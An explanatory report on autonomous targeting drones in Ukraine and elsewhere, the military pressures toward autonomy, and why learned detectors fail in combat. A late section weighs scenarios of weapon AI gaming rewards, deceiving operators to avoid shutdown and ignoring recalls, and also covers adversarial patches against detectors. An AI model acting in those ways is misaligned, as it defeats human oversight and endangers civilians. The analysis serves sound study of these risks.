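Drones that choose their own targets have flown in the war in Ukraine, mostly as tests. In May 2025 Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in groups of two to six. According to the Institute for the Study of War, these drones could detect, classify and select targets, and no operator had to authorise the strike. At that rate, Russia would launch roughly 900 to 1,500 a month, so even a weapon still in testing can make many attacks. In July 2026 a Russian strike killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian officials have attributed it to a drone of this kind.

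Ukraine has tested such weapons too. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced a "mother drone" that carries two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered 'mother drone' for first time* reports that the system's AI detects and selects targets independently. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the system really was.

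Fedorov later became defence minister. In 2026, after losing that post, he said Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports that there were no known deaths from those attacks by late August, but this is weak evidence that the drones harmed nobody, since independent investigators cannot easily examine strikes in occupied territory. The tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's rules. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages.

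Other armies have kept their experiments on test ranges. During the British-hosted Army Warfighting Experiment 2026, Australian, American and British soldiers programmed drone swarms that picked out targets in woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026).

In a January 2026 test in Karlskoga, Sweden, a small drone spotted several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). People had defined the mission and its limits, and they pressed the button to start it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans.

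The company behind the software had already explained its workings in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). A small YOLO detector, a descendant of the one Redmon and colleagues published, runs on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. The software then estimates how far away each object is from how wide it looks. For a simple camera,

distance = f × W / w

where W is the object's real width, w is its width in the picture in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. If f is 1,000, a vehicle three metres wide that takes up 30 pixels is 100 metres away. The software knows W only because the detector has told it what the object is, so mistaking a vehicle for one twice as wide would double the estimated distance. Averaging over many frames brought the error down to one or two metres in Scaleout's tests, but averaging cannot correct a vehicle that the detector misidentifies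 in every frame.

The software scores each detected object, using weights that people can change for each mission, and the drone pursues the object with the highest score. If the target disappears behind cover, the drone flies to where it last saw the target and looks again. It can also switch to a more valuable target that comes into view on the way. The drone is still choosing within a class of targets, or among a few classes, because people decided beforehand what the detector should recognise and how much each kind of target is worth.

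Accounts of the test differ on how closely it was supervised. Scaleout describes a flight with no network connection and no operator in the loop during the pursuit. InternetUA reports a continuous connection and a pilot on standby, who never had to intervene. The two accounts also name different drones, so they may be describing different flights. A standby pilot with a working link would have been on the loop, able to intervene. But the drone was designed for conditions where an enemy has cut the link, which would leave the pilot out of the loop.

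### The quadcopters near Bakhmut

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon killed soldiers concerns a Ukrainian test in 2024, which became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they searched a set area and attacked whatever targets they found, with nobody able to watch or recall them. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

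Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers were killed. UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence for the deaths. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and that the defence ministry did not comment on it.

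The test probably took place, but the death toll is less certain. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and wants Ukraine to lift its ban on fully autonomous attacks, so he has a reason to exaggerate. The quadcopters sent back no video and there was heavy fighting in that part of the front, so the inspection could show that men had died but not necessarily what had killed them. On the other hand, he volunteered that his side had done something its own rules now forbid, and if he had invented the result, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck for ten drones.

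It is also unclear how well the drones performed. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that nobody has compared them with piloted drones, and that attacking anything in an area risks killing civilians or friendly troops. A Ukrainian commander told reporters that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

An earlier claim, from Libya, is weaker. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had taken part in the country's civil war. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) quotes the panel's description of drones programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". That describes what the drones could do but does not establish that they attacked anyone in this mode, and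 the panel's report leaves it unclear whether they killed anybody. The claim about the Ukrainian test at least comes from a named person in the industry, who says that the drones chose the targets and that soldiers died.

Journalists and analysts have called several of these events "the first", partly because they count different things. Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the Bakhmut test would, if confirmed, be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. SOFX calls it the first "publicly acknowledged" case, which requires only that someone admit to it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* calls it the first "confirmed" case, which is wrong on the evidence so far.

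In Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the analyst Kateryna Bondar calls the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. These claims would be false without their qualifiers, because the Harpy was choosing its own targets decades earlier.

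### Jamming and the need for pilots

Jamming is the best-documented pressure toward more autonomy. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine developed machine vision largely because its drones were losing contact with their operators before reaching their targets.

How much autonomy a drone needs to withstand jamming depends on where the jammers are. If the link fails only in the last few hundred metres, a pilot can choose the target and terminal guidance can steer the drone the rest of the way. But the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with drones after launch. A pilot who loses the video feed that early cannot choose a target, so the drone has no target unless it finds one itself. Some drones avoid jamming by having no link at all. The Russian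 drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so, as dev.ua points out, Ukrainian jammers had nothing to suppress.

Armies also have other ways around jamming. Both sides turned to drones that carry video and commands over a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Russian developers worked on these alongside machine vision, probably to avoid waiting for the software to mature. Ukraine's ground robots use Starlink satellite terminals, which are harder to jam than ordinary radios. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that he expects Ukraine to make the robots autonomous in time. Even the latest machine vision works poorly on the churned-up ground between the armies, though. Jamming is a strong reason to want terminal guidance, but a weaker reason to let software choose targets as long as cables and satellites still work.

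Armies also want to reduce the number of pilots they need. A first-person-view drone normally requires one pilot per attack, and Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets. In January 2026, the software company Auterion took part in a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator used three drones to destroy three targets (Prus, 2026, *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*). According to Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the attacks, while software flew the drones, kept them apart and guided them to their targets.

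In the Florida test, one person did the work of three, according to the maker, though only on a range. The test did not measure how short of pilots armies are. It also kept a human in the loop, which gets harder as swarms grow. Kokhanovskyy, for example, is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only for the last step. If all 64 needed approval at once and one person took ten seconds over each, the last drone would wait more than ten minutes. To shorten that wait, an army could add operators, let one click approve many attacks, or stop requiring approval.

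### Speed and cost

Reaction speed is the oldest reason for letting a weapon fire by itself. It is a very strong reason when defending ships, bases and vehicles against missiles and rockets, since a crew may have only seconds to respond. It is much weaker for attacks on trucks or buildings, which rarely have to happen within a second. Scaleout's software needs to process a picture in about 30 milliseconds, during which its drone flies 60 centimetres, to steer accurately. A person could still take several seconds to approve the target without making the steering worse.

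The need for speed could spread if armies start fighting each other's machines. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, who asked in 2016 what the United States should do if a rival's "Terminators" make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more to keep up, and both might end up with less control over their forces. Scharre compares this to high-speed trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading, but nobody has that power over armies. The argument is plausible, but the closest evidence for it in Ukraine so far is interceptor drones, and the one in the Shahed trial still needed a person to click.

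The evidence on whether cost favors autonomy is mixed. A computer that can run a target detector costs a few hundred dollars, which removes an obstacle to autonomy but is not in itself a reason to replace the pilot. The Institute for the Study of War found in 2025 that ordinary piloted first-person-view drones were cheaper to make and easier to adapt than drones that choose their own targets. Ukraine's mother drone costs about $10,000 per mission, and Fedorov said that a missile can cost 300 to 500 times more, or $3 million to $5 million, but these figures mostly compare drones with missiles, not autonomous drones with piloted ones.

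### Rivalry and shortcuts in testing

Rivalry gives armies a reason to respond sooner to the other pressures. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicts in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) that by 2027 people will be fully or partly out of decisions about attacking targets. Mako argues that the first state to make fully autonomous attacks normal will put pressure on other states to follow, including those that would prefer to keep people involved. Officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the Ukrainian government was talking with defence companies about looser rules.

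Russia and Ukraine copy each other's weapons. After Russia introduced machine vision on the Lancet drone, Ukraine announced that it would build an equivalent. But Ukraine also hurried to match Russia's production of fibre-optic drones, which keep a pilot in control. Rivalry pushes armies to adopt whatever works for the other side, so it increases autonomy only when autonomous weapons work better than the alternatives.

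Many researchers worry that rivalry will also make armies cut corners on testing. One way to see why is to return to expected harm, N × p × d. Suppose another month of testing would lower the chance of an accident per attack by Δp. The month is worth it to an army if

N × Δp × d > C

where C is what the army loses by going a month without the weapon. A rival that is about to field something similar raises C, and so does being at war. The army also decides how heavily to count the harm, d, and may give foreign civilians less weight than its own soldiers. It could then skip tests that would be worthwhile if everyone's deaths counted equally.

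Scharre adds that armies tolerate accidents more than most institutions do. Accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, and accidents made up nearly a third of all deaths in the US forces. Nobody knows a new technology's accident rate in advance, so people under pressure to deliver can persuade themselves that it is low.

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed after entering this state, killing 19 people. The programme's manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. This is good evidence that schedule pressure can lead to skipped tests and deaths. But the pressure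 came from a budget, so the case does not show that foreign competition has the same effect, although a government that feared a rival might well set tighter deadlines.

Ukraine's guidance trial gives more cause for concern, since the ministry said it needed such tests to buy the best systems as quickly as possible. Each company got only three attempts, and the published criteria did not include telling military vehicles from civilian ones. A pilot chooses the target for now, but the omission would matter much more if the army later allowed the same drones to select targets without one.

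### Whether this is an arms race

Despite these worries, Scharre does not think that military AI competition is an arms race in the usual sense. He uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which two or more rival countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7% of its budget, so doubling that sum would have raised total spending by only about 0.7%.

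Those figures are old, and spending may be a poor measure of this competition. A computer that costs a few hundred dollars can make a piloted drone autonomous, so two armies could transform how they fight with little effect on their budgets. Scharre partly allows for this. He describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which steps that make one country safer make others less safe, and he thinks it could still produce badly tested weapons and faster wars. He objects to the phrase "arms race" partly because officials who believe they are in one may take shortcuts they would otherwise avoid, so he advises governments not to use it.

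Commanders' distrust of unreliable weapons works against greater autonomy. Soldiers want weapons that work and forces they can control, and armies often adopt new technology more slowly than companies do. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence of this. In 2025 a Ukrainian company commander said that his side was concentrating on fibre-optic drones, at a time when machine vision still performed poorly. The Bakhmut test was a one-off, even though the system's maker was eager to continue.

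But slow adoption does not guarantee careful testing. Scharre points out that the F-35 fighter took 25 years from concept to first deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. Adoption can also speed up once a weapon starts to work. Machine vision was "raw" in May 2025, but successful strikes with it increased tenfold during 2026.

Distrust also depends on soldiers seeing the failures. A pilot who watches a drone swerve into a pile of debris will complain. But if a drone without a video link hits a civilian van out of sight, the unit that launched it may count the mission as a success.

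## Why learned systems fail in combat

A drone can hit a civilian van even when its target detector works as well as it did in tests, because most of the objects it scans are not targets. Suppose a detector finds 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. If one object in 500 is a target, only about 17% of the objects it flags are targets. Combat can also raise the error rates well above those in the tests, mostly because of how engineers train learned systems.

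### Rare targets and false alarms

Among 100,000 objects, 200 are targets, and the detector flags 198 of them. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 other objects. That makes 1,196 alarms, of which 198 are right. In general, if t is the share of objects that are targets, s is the share of targets the detector finds, and f is the share of other objects it wrongly flags,

share of alarms that are right = s × t / (s × t + f × (1 − t))

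The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are wrong, here 83%. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses it together with the share of missed targets to judge drone detectors.

The result depends heavily on t, which is a property of the location, not the detector. The table shows the same detector in different settings. In the last two columns, the drone treats an object as a target only if the detector flags it in two separate looks.

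| Share of objects that are targets | Alarms right after one look | After two looks, errors independent | After two looks, half of false alarms repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 99.5% | 80% |
| 1 in 500 | 17% | 95% | 28% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 66% | 4% |

If a system wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects on each look, and the errors are independent, it will flag only 0.01% of them twice. But errors in successive video frames are far from independent, because a water tank that resembles a gun turret from above will still resemble one 30 milliseconds later. A second look from another angle or with another kind of sensor helps more because it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

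A better detector would also help, but it would have to raise far fewer false alarms. If one object in 500 is a target, 90% of alarms from a single look would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless object in 4,500, instead of one in 100.

The problem is worst for weapons that search an area for targets, and much smaller for terminal guidance, which only has to follow one.

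### Distribution shift

Distribution shift causes failures because training minimises average error across the training examples, so conditions that are rare in those examples hardly affect the result. Suppose a detector errs on 2% of pictures in clear weather and 50% in fog, and that 1% of the training pictures show fog. Its average error across that mix is about 2.5%. In a valley where 60% of the pictures show fog, the same detector's average error would be about 31%.

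Camouflage is a military example. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on seven of those kinds with and without camouflage. Its score for identifying and locating the vehicles, out of 100, was 86.6 without camouflage and 56.8 with it. The photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart rather than finding small vehicles from the air.

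The same experiment showed that engineers can recover some of the lost performance. The team used an image-editing model to add branches and nets to some of the training photographs, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without hurting performance on bare ones. Even covering parts of the vehicles with black bars raised it to 62.6. However, the engineers knew in advance that the vehicles would be camouflaged.

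In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 1,000 clear-weather aerial pictures of a simulated city to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and buildings. In clear weather 75% of its detections were right, but this fell to 16% in the hardest of three tests with mixed weather. Detectors trained on one kind of bad weather got 40 to 46% right in that test. Adding automatic checks based on rules such as "pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap" raised the clear-weather detector's share of correct detections from 16% to 54%, mostly by discarding wrong ones, but it still found only about one object in eight.

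How much a detector's score drops in a new place also depends on its design. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors to find landmines lying on the ground in Italy and tested them on scenes in the United States, where all 35 did worse. The best detector on the Italian scenes, a small version of YOLO, fell from 0.908 to 0.470 on a scale from zero to one. Another, RF-DETR-Large, fell only from 0.880 to 0.799, so an engineer who chose by the Italian scores alone would have picked the detector that did much worse in the United States.

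The detector that did better in unfamiliar places might be too slow for a cheap drone. It took about 45 milliseconds to process each picture on a data-centre graphics processor. Scaleout's attack drone needs to process a picture in about 30 milliseconds on a much weaker computer. The small YOLO took less than three milliseconds on the data-centre processor, so builders of small weapons have a practical reason to choose that kind of detector, even though it did worse in unfamiliar places.

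A lower score does not necessarily mean more accidents. Many of the landmine detectors missed more mines in the American scenes without raising many more false alarms, and a weapon that fails to detect a truck does not attack it. The small YOLO missed more mines and also raised many more false alarms. More than half of its alarms in the American scenes were wrong, compared with 8% in the Italian ones.

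### Misleading cues

A network can also learn to rely on a feature that happens to appear alongside the right answer. If all the tanks in the training pictures stand on grass and all the trucks on gravel, the network can tell them apart by the ground alone. The loss measures only whether the answer is right, so training can produce a network that relies more on the ground than on the vehicle.

Networks trained on radar pictures can learn to identify vehicles from the ground around them. Modern networks correctly identify about 99% of the pictures in MSTAR, a standard collection showing ten types of military vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every picture, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers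 had reported the problem by 2004, but MSTAR has remained the field's main benchmark.

The blanked pictures prove that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicles, but not that a network given the whole picture uses that information. Shaya tested this with a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, training on two simple scenes and testing on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. A network given only the vehicles got 30.8% right in the new scenes, so the background had caused some of the first network's errors. But removing it recovered only eight of the 74 percentage points lost, so most of the drop must have had other causes, such as changes in how the vehicles themselves appeared.

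Shaya repeated the MSTAR test with a model that had first learned from about 180,000 radar pictures. It scored 79.2% with the vehicles missing, higher than the ordinary network, so the broader training had not made it concentrate on the vehicle. The two models did equally well on the complete pictures, so the usual accuracy score did not show the difference.

Misleading cues also explain why a detector may repeat an error each time it looks at the same object. If it flags a van because of the road the van stands on, it is likely to make the same error in every frame of the van on that road.

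### Overconfidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, and a weapon could use that score to decide when to hold back. This works if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that predictions with a score of 0.8, for example, are correct about 80% of the time (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An overconfident classifier is right less often than its scores indicate.

Ordinary training encourages overconfidence in two ways. The usual loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. This loss keeps shrinking as p approaches one, so training continues to raise p even after the network labels every training example correctly. The network's probabilities also have to add up to one across the defined classes. Unless engineers include a class for "none of these", an unfamiliar object can receive a high score for a class it doesn't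 belong to.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to name broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tested them on other subtypes. In one test with 25 categories of everyday pictures, a standard network's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar subtypes to 61% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Confidence fell considerably more when the researchers blurred or otherwise damaged familiar pictures until accuracy fell equally far. The network was therefore more overconfident about clear pictures of new subtypes than about damaged pictures of familiar ones. None of the pictures were military, but the same problem could occur with a clear view of a new model of army truck.

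*TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) examined a task closer to military work, identifying radio transmitters from their signals, and found that 39.6% of high-confidence answers were wrong after conditions changed. Extra checks reduced this to 32.4%, but only by discarding about 40% of the high-confidence answers. Engineers also have no single dependable measure of uncertainty to use instead. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) found that no score was consistently best at spotting errors on radar images of ships, and that one common method did little better than chance.

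Confidence can also be too low. Fog lowered both the confidence of a drone detector and the number of drones it found, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026). *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) describes a case in which an attempt to improve calibration made it worse. The study used infrared pictures from drones, in which a person takes up about 0.09% of the image. A detection is usually judged correct by how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. If the true box is 4 pixels by 12, an error of two pixels sideways and one up or down cuts the overlap to 0.30, which counts as a miss. Training against this measure therefore lowered the confidence scores of detections that had found the person.

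A detector whose scores are too low is not necessarily safer, even though it would lead to fewer attacks at first. Soldiers who find that their drones ignore obvious targets may lower the score required for an attack, which also lets through more false alarms.

### Inputs altered by an adversary

An enemy can alter a scene so that a model makes a mistake. Training leaves networks sensitive to patterns that people would ignore, and an attacker can search for these patterns with much the same mathematics that engineers use to train the networks.

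Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns on a computer to lower a detector's confidence that it was seeing a vehicle from above, then printed them and tested them outdoors. The patterns had an effect in both settings, but the arrangement that worked best on the computer was not the best outdoors. Woo and Lee also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, which an enemy rarely would.

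Some analysts think the danger is exaggerated, largely because of that assumption. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, studied ways to hide objects from the US military's AI and found many infeasible because they require too much knowledge of the system or are impractical to carry out. RAND, which published the study, adds that combining different sensors reduces the risk further. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) points out that someone who can already get into a military network may find it easier to attack the software directly.

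An enemy may find it easier to learn a weapon's weaknesses when its software began as a public model. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, argue that an enemy can download such a model and study it for weaknesses. Adapting the model to military images changes only a small part of the network, so many of the weaknesses would probably remain. Some attack drones use adapted versions of published detectors, and drones with the same model could share its weaknesses.

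The RAND study covers attacks that hide objects, and these mainly cause a weapon to miss. Accidents are more likely when an enemy makes something harmless resemble a target, as with the inflatable tank in the hospital yard. An enemy can put out a decoy or throw a net over a vehicle without knowing anything about the model. In Stein and colleagues' test, ordinary netting lowered the detector's score by 26 points.

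### Badly specified goals

A goal is badly specified when the labels or rewards leave out something the designers care about. A system trained on them may score well but fail to do what the designers intended. For example, a detector trained on the label "tank" can identify tanks, but the label does not include whether the crew is surrendering or whether there are patients in the next building.

The omission has a precise effect on a machine that decides when to attack. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for hitting a target and a penalty of c for hitting anything else, and that an alarm is right with probability p. Attacking gives an expected reward of p − c × (1 − p), so a machine that maximises reward attacks whenever

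p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty c for attacking on a false alarm is 9, the machine attacks only when an alarm is more than 90% likely to be right. If the designers set c at 0.1, it attacks whenever that probability is above 9%, including on the alarms that are right 17% of the time. If they forget the penalty, it attacks at any probability above zero. A sensible penalty may still fail if the machine is overconfident, because it then overestimates the probability that an alarm is right.

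Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent learned to attack head-on in simulation, a real example of a gap in the reward. The agent still came second of eight in DARPA's trials, so its results alone would not have revealed the problem. The designers could see the problem by watching it fly, and they could have changed the reward. Designers would find it harder to notice an omission that matters only in a rare situation, such as when an enemy soldier drops his weapon.

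### Several learning agents

When several learning systems act together or against each other, the group may behave in ways nobody planned. Each system's best action depends on what the others do, and the others also change as they learn. Each system therefore ends up suited to the partners and opponents it trained with. It faces a distribution shift when it meets different ones or when an enemy changes tactics.

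Training against many opponents, as Lockheed Martin's team did, should make an agent less dependent on any one of them. Most published work on long-range air combat covers one-on-one fights, so there is little public evidence about larger groups. Feldman and colleagues expect people and AI working together in combat to behave in ways that current military thinking would not predict, though they did not test this. They base the prediction partly on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are almost inevitable in systems with many tightly connected parts whose workings are hard to see.

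Groups can also make mistakes without learning anything from each other. Suppose ten drones inspect each object with the 99% detector, and the swarm attacks if any one of them raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone flags a harmless object is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

With one target in 500 objects, only about 2% of the swarm's alarms would be correct, compared with 17% for a single drone. A swarm that attacked only when several drones agreed would be far more accurate. The rule for combining the drones' alarms can therefore matter more than a moderate improvement in the detector.

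### What war adds

Civilian robots have most of these problems too. A self-driving car trained in sunny weather may encounter snow, but an enemy can look for the conditions in which a weapon works worst and create them on purpose. Test results averaged over many conditions are therefore a poor guide to how the weapon will perform against such an enemy.

Engineers also have fewer pictures to train on. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) note that armed forces often restrict access to operational images, and that covering every viewpoint, distance and landscape would be too expensive. Their experiment used 8 or 24 real photographs of each of 15 vehicle types, collected from the web. With only eight photographs per type, adding artificial pictures improved detection by up to 8 percentage points.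 This gain is useful, but a picture generator trained on the same eight photographs may not accurately depict a side of the vehicle that none of them show.

Equipment changes during a war, so training pictures soon become outdated. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar target recognition, lists new types of target among the things such systems need to handle. Partial updates can reduce accuracy on the targets they leave out. Shaya trained a network on radar pictures of 40 vehicle types taken from a shallow angle and tested it on pictures taken from a steep one. It got 22.4% right. When Shaya added steep-angle training pictures for 30 of the types, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9%, and the network mislabeled nearly 90% of their pictures as one of the 30. Shaya calls these errors confident but reports no confidence scores. The radar operator knows the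 angle, so the suggested precaution is for the software to refer a picture to a person whenever it has no training pictures from a similar angle.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that if engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in Europe, the adjustments could make it worse in the tropics. The example is hypothetical, but the landmine detectors that did well in Italy and badly in the United States make it plausible.

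Smoke, dust and damage also change what a camera sees, sometimes within minutes. Ngu and colleagues included dust and fog in their simulated pictures, but not smoke or wrecked vehicles. A burnt-out tank still has the outline of a tank, so a drone may attack it, wasting its explosive and possibly killing people who are recovering the crew.

The lack of feedback may be the hardest of these problems to fix. When a self-driving car brakes for a shadow, it can record the event, and engineers can label the recording and use it for training. A loitering munition destroys its camera when it detonates. After the Bakhmut test, the pilots who inspected the area had no way to count the harmless objects the quadcopters had nearly attacked. Without such records, engineers cannot work out how many of a weapon's target detections are correct. Software can check for signs that conditions have changed, but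 a drone in its last few hundred metres of flight has only seconds, and *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that such tools need time to reach a decision.

Some wartime conditions are easier than civilian ones. A self-driving car has to cope with every street its owner takes, whereas a commander can choose to send a weapon only where targets are common and civilians are few. That raises t in the false-alarm formula, which can help more than a better detector. But the choice depends on knowing who is there, and that information may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives.

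### Reward hacking, deception and resistance to shutdown

Some critics expect autonomous weapons to fail in more dramatic ways. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, list nine risks in response to the draft text from the United Nations talks. They think the draft relies too heavily on testing and human oversight, and they conclude that "we can't reliably control" these weapons. They support the list with other people's research and invented scenarios, and ran no experiments of their own.

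The best-supported problem Colijn and Podar describe is degradation, their term for a model's loss of accuracy when conditions change after training. They give changed uniforms as an example, and the experiments with camouflage, weather and new scenes all show this kind of loss in narrow perception models. Their complaint that the models are black boxes also has support. Networks identified 99% of MSTAR's vehicles with no outward sign of how much the background could contribute. But Shaya found this out with a simple test, so the right experiment can reveal a lot about an opaque model. That weakens Colijn and Podar's related claim that nobody can measure or control what they do not understand.

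They also warn that weapons may adapt to complex surroundings in unforeseen ways, and they link this to "grokking". In machine learning, grokking happens during training, when a network that has memorised its examples abruptly starts to handle new ones well. The detectors in most of these experiments stop learning when training ends, so a weapon that uses one can fail in new conditions but does not develop new strategies in flight.

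Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. Colijn and Podar list specification gaming separately, but it is almost the same thing. There is some evidence of both in narrow systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as the dogfighting agent. An image classifier has no reward to pursue while it is in use, though it can learn misleading cues in training, which is a similar problem. Colijn and Podar's scenarios go beyond both kinds of system, because the weapons in them choose for themselves what kinds of things to attack. No army has confirmed using such a weapon. In one scenario, a weapon told to reduce the sound of gunfire attacks building sites and fireworks. In another, a weapon that keeps learning during a war begins to destroy bridges and power plants.

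In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Colijn and Podar give the example of a surveillance drone that treats aid convoys as suspicious and follows them, but ordinary misclassification would explain this equally well. The distinction matters because training on more pictures of aid convoys would help with a classification error but might not correct a wrong goal. Colijn and Podar's point that machines do not understand human values applies even without advanced AI. A drone that attacks a target in a crowded market may have no software for recognising a crowd.

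Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during tests and differently afterwards, requires a much more general system than a network that draws boxes around trucks. In Colijn and Podar's scenario, a surveillance system raises false alarms so that its operators will not shut it down for poor performance. To do this deliberately, it would need to represent its operators, predict their decisions and prefer to keep running, and a truck-detecting network does none of this. The scenario would be less far-fetched for a weapon controlled by a general-purpose model, and the Russian freelancers planned to let a small language model decide when to attack.

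The argument that a weapon might resist shutdown rests on the same assumption. Colijn and Podar imagine a unit under orders to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall because it conflicts with the mission. Current weapons can be impossible to stop for much simpler reasons. The quadcopters near Bakhmut reportedly had no link that anyone could have used to recall them.

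## How much harm accidents can do, and how much they have done

A weapon that nobody can recall may repeat the same mistake until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre argues that autonomous weapons could fail less often than weapons with a human in the loop and still be more dangerous, because each failure could do more harm before anyone corrected it.

### Inherent hazard and damage potential

Inherent hazard is how much harm a machine can do by performing a task wrongly in a given place. A self-driving car has a much lower inherent hazard on a closed track than on a street full of pedestrians. A weapon's inherent hazard depends mainly on its warhead, the kind of target it looks for and who is nearby. Scharre rates a 2,000-pound bomb as more hazardous than a taser, and thinks that a weapon that targets people generally endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars.

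Damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it, depends on the inherent hazard and the time until correction, which in turn make the weapon's rate of attack, ammunition and range important. Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one captures most of this. Suppose that once a weapon starts to fail, each attack kills h people. It makes r attacks a minute, a person needs T minutes after the first wrong attack to stop it, and it has ammunition for M attacks. Then

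damage potential = h × min(M, 1 + r × T)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose a drone carries 20 small missiles and can fire one every ten seconds (M = 20, r = 6), and each wrong attack kills two people.

| Where the human is | Time until correction | Wrong attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | None, since the drone waits for approval | 1 | 2 |
| On the loop, quick to react | 30 seconds | 4 | 8 |
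| On the loop, slow to understand the fault | 4 minutes | 20 | 40 |
| Out of the loop | No correction during the mission | 20 | 40 |
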